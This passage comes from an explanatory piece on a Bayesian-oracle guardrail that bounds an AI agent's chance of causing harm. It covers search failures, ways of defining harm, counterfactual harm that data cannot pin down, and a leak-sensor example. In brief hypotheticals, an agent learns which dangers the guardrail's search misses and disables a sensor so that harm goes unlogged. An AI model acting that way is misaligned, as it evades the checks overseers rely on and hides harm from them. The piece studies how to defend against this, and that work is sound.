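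For a real world model, nobody can list all the theories and find the maximum. Sampling from the posterior often misses the theory that gives the maximum. A hundred samples would miss theory 3 about 37% of the time, and it would take about 6,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing a theory with a weight of 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

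They suggest training a network to sample at a low "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring theories. If the score is weight times chance of harm, sampling in proportion to it would return theory 3 about 83% of the time. Squaring the scores first would raise this to 98%. They also suggest using partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, because a complete theory of the world is too large to work with.

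A failed search makes the guardrail too permissive. One alarming theory is enough to block an action, but if the search misses it, the reported maximum is too low and is no longer an upper limit on the chance of harm. An agent that proposes the actions might also learn which dangers the search tends to miss.

### Defining harm

The bounds treat harm as a yes-or-no event to which every theory gives a probability, so they need a definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a causal account, on which a decision harms a person if it causes harm to them, from a counterfactual account, on which it harms them if they would have been better off without it. The accounts give different answers when a valve operator wrecks a pump that was about to fail anyway, because the operator caused the damage but the owner is no worse off. Bengio and colleagues leave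 the choice of account open.

Even with an agreed definition of harm, more data may not settle the chance of harm. Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. Under one theory, the same patients recover either way, so the drug harms nobody. Under another, it saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have recovered. No trial can separate these theories, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. On the counterfactual account, the chance of harm is 0 under the first theory and 50% under the second. If both are in the plausible set, the guardrail will keep reporting 50% however much trial data it gets.

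A forum post introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* accepts that getting the harm estimates probably requires solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of making a system report what it has worked out internally. The post describes the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, not a formal proof of safety.

A related problem arises when the data on harm come from a record that can fail. Suppose a plant logs its leaks, and one theory predicts actual leaks while another predicts logged leaks. They make the same predictions while the log is accurate, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If an agent disables the sensor, the data start to favour the theory about the log, under which an unrecorded leak is not harmful. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories will probably still be in the set just before the agent disables the sensor. If disabling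 it is a harm under the theory about actual leaks, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.
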